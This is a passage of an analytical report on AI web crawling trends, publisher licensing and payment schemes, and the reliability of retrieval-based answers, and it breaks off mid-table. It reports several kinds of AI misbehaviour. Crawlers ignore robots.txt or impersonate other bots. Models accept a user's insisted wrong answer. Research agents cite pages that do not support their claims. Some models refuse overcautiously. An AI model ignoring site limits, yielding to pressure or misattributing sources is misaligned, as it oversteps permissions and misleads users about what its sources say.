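TollBit, which builds payment systems between publishers and AI crawlers, found an early shift towards retrieval on its customers' websites. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that retrieval crawlers made more requests than training crawlers in the first quarter of 2025, and that their requests had grown by 49% in one quarter. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of that year, while fetches for users' requests rose by about 33% and crawls for AI search indexes by about 59%.

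Growth in these three groups doesn't easily account for the growth in all AI crawling, which TollBit put at 29% in the third quarter and 20% in the fourth, or 55% over the two quarters. If the three groups made up all the crawling, nearly all of it would have to be search indexing to reach that total. Either other bots grew faster, or the figures cover different sets of bots or websites.

Cloudflare's figures suggest that retrieval has not lowered the demand for scraped text. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of AI crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* gives the shares in a Cloudflare chart from about that time as 51.8% for training, 36.6% for mixed crawlers and 8.6% for search.

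Cloudflare and TollBit both benefit commercially if publishers believe that AI companies take a lot of valuable text and would pay for it. Cloudflare sells tools that identify, block and charge crawlers. The website that hosts TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) advertises a paywall for bots and licensed access for retrieval. These interests are a reason for caution about the companies' interpretations, but they aren't evidence that the counts are wrong.

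### How 80% became 36%

Cloudflare also reported in *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) that training accounted for 79% of AI crawling in July 2025, up from 72% a year earlier. Together with the later claim of 22% in spring 2025, this would mean that training's share more than tripled in a few months.

Most of the difference comes from mixed crawlers. When the company introduced its categories, in Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025), they were training, search, user action and undeclared. Googlebot was not part of that breakdown. The later series includes it. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), from a company that tracks which software websites use, gives figures from the later series for July 2025, and leaving out the mixed crawlers brings back the original result:

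35.7 / (100 − 54.6) ≈ 79%

Search works out at 17%, which also matches the 2025 post. The two series therefore describe the same traffic with and without mixed crawlers.

The same calculation for July 2026 gives a surprising result. These figures use the labels that applied on 1 August 2026:

| Share of AI crawler requests | July 2025 (%) | July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including mixed crawlers in the total | 35.7 | 44.5 |
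| Mixed | 54.6 | 40.0 |
| Training, leaving mixed crawlers out | 79 | 74 |
| Search, leaving mixed crawlers out | 17 | 19 |

Training's share of all AI crawling rose, but its share of crawling with a single declared purpose fell. Both could happen because mixed-purpose crawling's share of the total shrank so much.

The mixed share in TechnologyChecker's data fell mainly because Googlebot's share dropped from 41.9% to 23.8% in a year. In each of the three quarters listed, the mixed share equals the combined shares of Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, to the second decimal place. For the third quarter of 2026, the sum is 23.80 + 7.88 + 7.18 = 38.86%. These figures suggest a simpler explanation than TechnologyChecker's, which is that companies are splitting up their all-purpose crawlers. Much of the apparent rise in training crawling therefore reflects a decline in Google's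 share of the traffic, and shares alone can't show whether Google crawled less or everyone else crawled more.

Cloudflare has also changed its labels twice since the summer of 2026. TechnologyChecker looked up the same 28 days, ending on 22 June 2026, on three occasions:

| When TechnologyChecker read the data | Training (%) | Mixed (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 52.3 | 34.2 | 10.1 |
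| 1 August 2026 | 45.9 | 40.5 | 10.1 |
| 1 October 2026 | 51.2 | 40.5 | 4.9 |

Cloudflare twice changed how it categorized the same set of requests, first moving some from training to mixed, then moving others from search to training. The second change halved the search share, so a figure from this series is hard to interpret without the date it was read.

The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Under the October labels, and again without mixed crawlers, training's share of requests fell from 92% in the third quarter of 2025 to 78% a year later, while the combined share of search and user requests rose from 7% to 19%. Cloudflare's data, like TollBit's, therefore show crawling shifting towards retrieval.

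### Different websites, months and bots

Sources still disagree about how large retrieval already is. TollBit counts visits to publishers, which may get more retrieval traffic than other sites because people often ask chatbots about the news. Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User made 14.9% of AI crawler requests to news sites in the first week of August 2025, close behind GPTBot at 17.4%. Across all its customers' websites in July, ChatGPT-User made only 2.4% of these requests and GPTBot made 28.1%.

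The type of website can't explain the whole difference. In TechnologyChecker's figures for the third quarter of 2026, training made up 41.1% of AI crawling on Cloudflare's news and media sites, while search and user requests together made up only 9.4%. Even if some of the mixed crawling is retrieval, this is very different from TollBit's finding that retrieval had overtaken training a year earlier. TollBit's customers are publishers that chose to monitor or charge crawlers, which may make them unusual even among news sites.

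The Cloudflare and TollBit trends also look more contradictory than they are because people compare different months. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) gives volumes instead of shares. GPTBot's crawling peaked in June 2025 and ended November slightly above its January level. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, roughly doubled its crawling in the first half of the year, then fell back to about 10% above where it started. So the two best-known training crawlers also slowed on Cloudflare's network during the period when TollBit recorded its 15% fall. Crawling for users' requests, meanwhile, grew more than 21-fold between January and early December, from a very low base.

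Not every network saw this. Elbeyoglu's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) says that the security company HUMAN measured a 136% rise in training crawls over 2025, with the steepest growth from August to October. Fortune (2026) reported HUMAN figures that put training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, although that share was shrinking. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 75% for another large network. Training is the largest clearly labeled purpose, or close to it, on all these networks except TollBit's.

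All these counts have trouble counting bots that hide their identity. Cloudflare's series includes only crawlers whose identity Cloudflare can verify, so it leaves out scrapers that imitate a person's browser. It sorts the crawlers by the purpose their operators declare. A later edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes AI browsers and agents replacing the crawlers that identified themselves by name. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that AI companies have dozens of interchangeable scraping tools.

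Some bots also use another crawler's name. TechnologyChecker cites HUMAN's finding that 5.7% of requests using the names of 16 AI crawlers were fake, as were 16.7% of those using the name ChatGPT-User. A network that relies on the name would overcount user requests. The fake share can be far higher on a small website, which gets few real crawlers. One site owner could not confirm 62% of the requests he was able to check, although half of the unconfirmed traffic came from a single address.

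### The figures for autumn 2026

The latest monthly figures come from the same Cloudflare series, which TechnologyChecker read on 1 October 2026. Elbeyoglu, who runs the search-optimisation company SEOmator, read it on 10 October and got nearly identical results for September.

| Purpose | September 2025 (%) | January 2026 (%) | June 2026 (%) | September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37.5 | 43.9 | 52.7 | 44.0 |
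| Mixed | 58.6 | 50.9 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| Search | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| User requests | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Undeclared | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The share of AI crawling done for search quadrupled between January and September. Training's share fell nearly nine points after June, mostly because of one company's crawler, so the fall may not be the start of a lasting decline. ClaudeBot's share of AI crawling doubled from 9.9% in May to 19.8% in June, and Elbeyoglu thinks Anthropic was re-crawling pages in bulk. By September its share was back down to 12.0%. That drop accounts for nearly eight of the nine points, although other training crawlers' shares also rose and fell in those months.

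A falling share also doesn't have to mean fewer requests. Training requests would have stayed level between June and September if total AI crawling had grown by 20%. Over the full year, a fall in training requests is less likely. Training's share rose from 40.8% in the third quarter of 2025 to 47.6% in the third quarter of 2026, so requests would have fallen only if total AI crawling had shrunk by more than 14%. Other evidence suggests that crawling grew strongly. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reported in September that the data company 51Degrees had found a rise of more than 60% in visits from AI bots over twelve months.

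### Blocking, and what it does to the counts

Website owners have also made training crawls harder. They usually refuse crawlers with robots.txt, a file listing the pages they want crawlers to leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Cloudflare can block the request itself, and since July 2025 it has blocked training crawlers by default for websites that newly join its network.

Site owners block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, more often than its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Elbeyoglu reports that in a scan of 4,261 robots.txt files from leading websites on 5 October 2026, 546 disallowed GPTBot from at least part of the site and 338 explicitly allowed it, while 279 disallowed OAI-SearchBot and 316 allowed it. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* found that nearly four in ten of the world's top websites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells scraping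 tools, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Cloudflare's.

Many crawlers ignore robots.txt requests. TollBit found that 30% of AI bots' fetches in the fourth quarter of 2025 violated a site's robots.txt. For ChatGPT-User the figure was 42%, although some of those fetches may have come from other bots using its name.

Mixed crawlers, which collect pages for both search and AI training, are a harder problem, because a site that blocks Googlebot also disappears from Google's search results. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September, websites that blocked training would also block mixed crawlers, but it then dropped the plan. Its replacement, agreed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, lets a site refuse training and still appear in search (Cloudflare, 2026, *Have it both ways*). Google and Apple already honoured such requests when it launched (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare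 Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*), and Microsoft plans to follow in early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). About 17% of the websites on Cloudflare's network block AI training, but under 1% refuse search.

These rules make traffic a worse guide to training. When a site opts out of training under the new arrangement, Googlebot still visits as before, and only Google's use of the page changes. Cloudflare's totals also include requests that websites refused, so a training crawler whose requests are repeatedly refused still adds to the count without collecting any text. In the first half of 2026, 7.9% of AI crawler requests received a "forbidden" response, according to TechnologyChecker.

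### Would retrieval be the cause of a decline?

If declared training crawls did begin a lasting fall, retrieval would be only one possible reason, and each of the others would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Retrieval replaces training text | A developer's training crawls fall after it adds search, and its next models train on less web text |
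| The developer already has the pages | Repeat visits to old pages fall, while visits to new and changed pages continue |
| Websites block training crawlers | Crawls fall on sites that block them but not on similar sites that stay open |
| Synthetic text, licensed archives or expert-written tasks take over | Their share of training collections rises, whether or not the model can search |
| Other companies do the scraping | Declared crawls fall while undeclared ones rise |

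Anthropic's case is close to a natural test of the first explanation. The company added web search to Claude in March 2025 for paying users in the United States, and by May for everyone. ClaudeBot's crawling roughly doubled in the first half of that year, when it should have slowed if search had reduced Anthropic's need for training text. The decline that followed could be a delayed effect of search, but Anthropic could also have finished a large collection. ClaudeBot's short burst in June 2026 fits the second interpretation better, since Claude had been able to search throughout.

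OpenAI's crawling looks more like substitution. GPTBot's share of AI crawling fell from 12.6% in January 2026 to 6.2% in September, while search and user requests grew from 19% to 45% of the company's own AI crawling. But ChatGPT could search the web long before January, and GPTBot is the crawler that robots.txt files name most often. OpenAI may also have most of the old pages it wants. The figures can't separate these causes, and because they are shares, they don't show whether the number of GPTBot requests fell.

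Developers' published accounts of their training data offer little evidence that retrieval is replacing scraped text. The largest training collections have kept growing, even though developers now build models to use search tools. Synthetic text is more likely than retrieval to reduce the need for new pages, since scraped pages made up a minority of the pretraining data released with K2-Horizon. However, much synthetic text starts from scraped pages, which the developer needs to collect only once. Developers use expert-written tasks mostly in the later stages of training, so these tasks probably compete with scraped text for money more than they replace it.

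The experiments on retrieval and pretraining also give little reason to expect demand for scraped text to fall. Most of the benefit of a datastore came from text the model had already trained on, and models that learned to look up facts still needed ordinary text to learn language and skills.

Better evidence would require two kinds of data that nobody publishes together. The first is a count, across a fixed group of websites, of how many different pages each company's crawlers fetched for each purpose and how many of those pages were new. Cloudflare could produce something close to this. The second is how much newly scraped text went into each of the companies' models, which only the developers could supply.

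### From training licences to payment for answers

The market for licensed text has changed more clearly than crawling has. *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI* (Pachal, 2026) cites a newsletter's count of 94 publicly announced licensing deals, of which only about four in ten still include training rights. Pachal concludes that AI companies now license text to improve answers rather than to build better models, and that publishers should stop expecting payment for training.

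The count doesn't show that developers want less text for training. Four in ten is still a large minority. Developers also have less reason to pay for text that they can collect for free and may be entitled to use, and American law has so far looked more favourable to training than to retrieval. The shift in deals could therefore result from legal risk and bargaining power, even if developers want as much training text as before.

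Once a developer has trained on an article, it cannot easily return it and may never need another copy, so a single payment for an archive suits training. Answering questions through retrieval requires current articles repeatedly, so a publisher that keeps producing them has something to sell every day.

Cloudflare first tried regular payment by charging crawlers for visits, in a private test it announced in July 2025 (*Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)*, 2025). A website owner sets one flat price per request and chooses which crawlers have to pay. When a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The crawler can then repeat the request with a message accepting the price. Cloudflare handles the payment.

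Charging for visits is flawed, as Conroy acknowledges, because the publisher's income depends on how often a page is crawled rather than how often it is used. Suppose a crawl costs one cent. If a search company crawls a page once and uses its stored copy in 5,000 answers, the publisher earns one cent. If another company crawls the page every day for a year and never uses it, the publisher earns $3.65. A fee of a tenth of a cent per answer would instead bring in $5 from the first company and nothing from the second.

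In July 2026, Cloudflare began turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, with two named partners:

- **Ceramic.ai**, a search company, pays publishers who opt in when their content appears in its search results. Publishers also get reports on which queries led to their pages and which extracts appeared.
- **You.com** offers payment on demand. An agent can buy a particular piece of premium content when it needs it, without an advance commitment.

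Cloudflare calls these arrangements experiments, and its announcement did not include rates for either. Payment for use depends on the search company's records, because a publisher can see when a crawler visits but not what happens to the text afterwards. Ceramic pays when a page appears in its results, whether or not a model relies on it for an answer.

Large publishers still negotiate individually. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, far fewer than the 94 in Pachal's source, so the two lists must use different definitions. Weiss and colleagues also say that most licences are still custom-made and unlikely to replace all the income publishers are losing from search visits, advertising and affiliate links. Licences do not seem to bring many readers either. In TollBit's data, the click-through rate from AI tools to websites with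 AI licensing deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth.

All these prices depend on whether a company can get the same text without paying. People Inc., a large American publisher, blocks unauthorised bots aggressively and usually lets approved ones in under a licence. Its innovation chief, Jonathan Roberts, admits that it can't stop them all, because some pose as Google's crawler or send their requests through home internet connections. He told Pachal that the big AI companies declare their crawlers and that the disguised bots are not theirs. In September 2026, Guaglione (2026) reported in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* that more than 300 publishing executives were going to Washington to press Congress to crack down on bots that scrape without permission.

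## How reliable are answers built from retrieved sources?

A system can retrieve the right page and still give a wrong answer, or give the right answer but cite a page that says something else. An answer is faithful if it says what its cited sources say. A faithful answer can still be wrong, because it can repeat a mistake in its sources.

Suppose someone asks when the village bridge opened, and the right answer is 1874. The system can fail in at least five ways:

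| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | It returns pages about a bridge of the same name in another county |
| The passage isn't enough | It describes the bridge's ironwork but gives no date |
| The model ignores the passage | The passage says 1874, but the model answers 1880 from memory |
| The model misreads the passage | Work began in 1871 and the bridge opened in 1874, but the model answers 1871 |
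| The citation doesn't support the claim | The model answers 1874 but links to the pub's menu |

### How errors add up

Let f be the share of questions for which the system finds the right passage, and u the share of those that the model then answers correctly. Let m be the share it gets right without the passage, from memory or by guessing. Then

accuracy = f × u + (1 − f) × m

If f is 90%, u is 95% and m is 20%, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

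An accuracy of 87.5% may be acceptable for one fact, but agents often need several facts in a row, as in the search for the birthplace of the ironworks' founder. If a question takes five such steps, errors are independent, and any one error makes the final answer wrong, the agent succeeds about 51% of the time (0.875⁵).

Searching again and checking each step both change this figure. The rates in the table below are made up for illustration. The second search finds half of the passages the first one missed. The checker catches 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones.

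| Set-up for each of the five steps | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| A second search when the first fails | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| One search and a checker that stops the run if it rejects an answer | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| One search and a checker that sends a rejected step back once | 78% | 12% | 10% |

Better searching alone can't raise accuracy above about 77% over five steps, because the model misuses the retrieved passage 5% of the time at each step (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A checker that can only stop the run removes most wrong answers but also some right ones. Checking increases the number of right answers only if the system can try again.

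Real steps are not independent. A question that is easy at one step tends to be easy at the others, which would make the plain five-step run succeed more than 51% of the time. Retries also help less than the table suggests, because the second attempt often fails the way the first one did. For example, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that when a guess did not fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and go back to the question, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same weak guess.

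### Finding the passage and getting it to the model

On hard questions, search agents find the passage they need far less than 90% of the time. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested two open models as search agents on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark with a fixed document collection. Qwen3.5 retrieved about 50% of the pages that contained the answers and answered 29% of the questions correctly. Nemotron retrieved about 25% of the pages and answered 13% of the questions correctly.

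Searching more may not make answers more reliable. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on the same benchmark and found that neither the number of searches nor context size explained their accuracy. Accuracy depended on whether their queries retrieved the evidence, which tended to happen early or not at all. Weaker agents mostly needed better queries, while stronger ones more often found the evidence but still answered incorrectly.

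A passage can also get lost between the search engine and the model. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traced passages through a typical pipeline, which filters and reranks pages and then extracts the parts that seem useful. Of the supporting passages that reached the extraction stage, 42.7% never got to the agent. Later searches recovered only a minority of the supporting passages the pipeline left out at first.

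Pagadala and colleagues tested this step directly on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Their agents see a title and a short preview of each result and have to open a page to read more. In ordinary searches, Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in 24% of runs and Nemotron in 19%. When the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, these shares rose only to 40% and 38%. Putting the decisive passage straight into the context worked much better, raising accuracy over ordinary searching by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, although both figures are rough because there were so few questions.

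A better search ranking can therefore leave the answers almost unchanged. In the larger set of 100 questions, the share of answer pages found rose 8.6 points when each search showed 20 results instead of five, while accuracy rose 0.5 points (interval −5 to +6).

### When the passage isn't enough

A passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Because this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, software can apply it before the model replies, but a false context can also count as sufficient.

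Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient to answer it, while one that explains what a 404 error is and why it appears is highly relevant but insufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

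Joren's group used this method to sort the questions in three standard tests. In Musique, whose questions take two to four steps to answer, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. Models often answered anyway, and adding retrieved text made them less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them without retrieval and 18.6% with it. For Gemma, Google's smaller open model, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

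Some of those refusals were overcautious, and retrieval improved accuracy overall. The larger models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so a system should not always decline in such cases. Sometimes the models had learned the answer in training or guessed right on a yes-or-no question. In other cases the passage supplied one fact the model lacked, and the model supplied the rest from its training.

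Newer models are very good at detecting when a search has returned only irrelevant documents. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three small models five irrelevant documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 identified more than 99% of the questions as unanswerable, and GPT-5-nano identified 94%.

Models have more trouble rejecting passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. When Pagadala and colleagues gave the same Gemma 4 model such passages, it declined to answer about 71% of the questions, while Nemotron almost never declined. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers tested each model only on questions it had already answered wrongly from memory, which excludes any it would have declined from the start.

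*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on the same questions without retrieval, with one search, and with repeated searches. Some questions had no answer in the available documents. The table shows how accurately the Gemini models answered and how often they correctly declined the unanswerable questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no retrieval (%) | One search (%) | Repeated (%) | Correctly declined, no retrieval (%) | One search (%) | Repeated (%) |
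|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.9 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 56.7 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.8 | 56.8 | 59.4 | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 38.5 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 6.7 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 |

Here retrieval made the models decline to answer more often, the opposite of what Joren's group found. For the last two models in the table, one likely reason is that they rarely declined without retrieval, so their rate had little room to fall. That doesn't explain the first two, which already declined about half of these questions without retrieval. Repeated searching then made every model decline less often, by 4 to 12 points, perhaps because an agent that keeps searching eventually finds something that resembles an answer. The extra searching raised accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

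### Getting a system to decline

The simplest remedy is to train a model to say "I don't know" when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues tried this, and the trained models often gave more correct answers but still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. For one of them, Mistral 3, training that made it decline more often also made it give fewer correct answers.

A separate check worked better. The researchers asked the model how confident it was, had a second model judge whether the context was sufficient, and combined the two signals to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk of error was above a chosen level, which a hospital could set lower than a trivia app. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by up to 2 to 10 percentage points, depending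 on the model. The sufficiency check gave no improvement for Gemma on Musique. Confidence is a weak signal by itself, according to research reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026).

The search method also affects how easily a model can recognise that a search has failed. An embedding search always returns the nearest passages, however poor the match. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), the model instead sets conditions on the words a passage must contain, so a search can return nothing. The researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. An agent using the new method then gave wrong answers to 8.3% of the questions, compared with 12.8% for a conventional agent, and refused to answer 82.8%, compared with 76.7%.

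Google has built the sufficiency check into a product that searches again instead of declining to answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies. If the first search finds nothing on allergies, the checking model identifies the gap and suggests a search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to choose between four document collections. Google ran this test itself, and the high score on questions that have answers doesn't show what the system does when the patient's file contains nothing about allergies.

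### When memory and source disagree

Researchers test this kind of conflict by giving a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares studies with very different results. In a 2021 study, researchers replaced a name in a passage with another, and models gave their memorised answer 47% of the time. In a later study, researchers used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, since a swapped name often clashes with the rest of its passage.

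Following the passage is desirable only when the passage is right. *Three Regimes* cites another study in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of a set of questions correctly from memory, but only 33.7% when it also saw a plausible passage that contradicted the right answer. A model that always followed its context would correct outdated memories but also accept every false passage.

Pagadala's group studied a more everyday conflict, in which the model gives a wrong answer and then sees the evidence. They recorded wrong answers that four open models gave from memory, then supplied passages containing the right answer. In some conversations, the model's own mistake came first, stated confidently. In others, a user insisted the mistake was correct and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the share of right answers.

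| Model | Passages only (%) | After its own confident mistake (%) | When the user insists on the mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Three of the models nearly always corrected their own mistake once they had the evidence, so this failure depends heavily on the model. Nemotron repeated its mistake in 27.5% of cases, and in 49.1% when the user insisted. When the user insisted, OpenAI's gpt-oss accepted the wrong answer in only 4.7% of cases but declined to answer in 8.3%, up from 0.4%. A system could avoid some of these errors by searching before it first answers, or by leaving the earlier answer out of the context when it checks the evidence.

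*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text supplied in the prompt is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is discouraging because retrieval should help most with facts that change. If a model learned the name of a previous prime minister from thousands of pages, one new article may not be enough to change its answer.

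Agents also let their memory guide the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that as a search went on, agents increasingly looked for support for their own guesses, and they seldom followed leads from the pages they had retrieved. Even when a search returned evidence for the right answer, they often didn't use it in the next three rounds. Fang and colleagues similarly suspected that when retrieval didn't help in their experiments with MMLU exam questions, the model was more likely to be ignoring the passages than following misleading ones.

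### Misreading and long inputs

The "passages only" column above gives a rough measure of how well models read. Three of the four models answered correctly about 95% of the time, the rate assumed in the earlier arithmetic. Some wrong answers were not misreadings, because the passages always contained the words of the answer but not necessarily every step needed to reach it.

A model may answer questions about a document correctly partly because it is already familiar with the subject. *MemoReason* (2026) is designed to test this by replacing the names, places and dates in a document with invented ones while keeping the question and the necessary reasoning the same. If familiarity does help, results on Wikipedia pages overstate how well a model would read a company's internal documents, which are full of names that no model has seen.

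The passages in the Pagadala experiment were also short, totaling at most 3,000 words. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models given long inputs used the relevant passage best when it was at the beginning or end, and often missed it in between.

Nemotron's results show that a long search can interfere with a simple reading task. When given only the decisive passages, it answered correctly in 93 of 104 attempts (89%). When it started with the same passages but could also keep searching, it was right in only 21 of 52 runs (40%). In 19 runs, it searched until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned nothing when prompted for a final answer. Qwen3.5 scored 89% and 88% in the same two conditions, so long inputs don't have to cause this failure. A rule that stops the search once the context is sufficient might prevent it.

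### When the citation doesn't support the claim

A citation helps a reader verify an answer only if the cited source supports it. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was false or its source did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

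Those tools have since changed, and newer models do better on legal questions. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), GPT-5 had consistently low hallucination rates, including 0% in several settings. Questions with a false assumption were particularly difficult, because the model has to notice the error as well as find the relevant law.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' news answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

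Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The sourcing figure includes answers with no source at all. Gemini raised it a great deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants. In one answer, Gemini attributed claims about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of them. The Radio France programme it quoted was satire.

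The broadcasters were judging how AI companies used their journalism, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' sources where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The study also had no comparison with people answering the same questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Fast-changing stories were the hardest, although retrieval should be most useful for them. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a similar BBC test a few months earlier to 37% in this study.

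Research agents, which write long reports from many web pages, have a similar weakness. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports answering 130 research questions. Their software matched each claim to its citation and fetched the cited page. A model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page on the right topic (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
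|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a claim is right. Opus 4.6 scored well below the older Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better.

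The judge also marked a claim as unsupported if the page didn't mention it or the evidence was unclear, so these figures don't mean that half the claims were false. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Other audits give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

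The result on search depth is harder to explain away, because the scoring stayed the same. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, and measured how often the cited page supported the claim:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

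Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller's group thinks the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. Longer research may also produce more detailed claims, which are harder to support with a single page. Either way, more searching can help an agent find an answer while making its citations less reliable.

### Checking claims and training for faithfulness

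A second model can compare every claim with its source before the user sees the answer, but these checkers also make mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's set of factuality tests, uses models to judge whether long answers stick to a given document, and it compared these judges' verdicts with people's on 320 answers. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of 68 unfaithful answers but wrongly rejected 69 of 252 faithful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 unfaithful answers and wrongly rejected 42 faithful ones.

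That is much worse than the checker in the earlier calculation. But judging a whole answer is harder than judging one claim, because a single unsupported detail makes the answer unfaithful. A practical checker would compare one claim with one passage at a time, and send doubtful claims to a person or back for another search.

Training could prevent some of these errors, but only if the reward depends on the citations. A reward for the right final answer, like the one in Search-R1, doesn't penalise citing the wrong page. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents with reinforcement learning, includes tests for two kinds of citation error. Citation recall penalises factual claims that have no citation, and citation precision checks whether a cited extract contains key information from the claim. The precision test accepts an extract that supports only some of the key points, so an agent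 could score well on it and still get a number or date wrong. A reward for faithfulness would need a stricter standard, and it would also train the model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Does retrieval reduce errors overall?

FACTS scores memory and search separately. Models answer one set of questions from their weights alone and another using a search engine that is the same for every model. The leaderboard also reports how often each model declined to answer, so readers can calculate how often it answered incorrectly.

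| Model | Right from memory (%) | Wrong from memory (%) | Right with search (%) | Wrong with search (%) |
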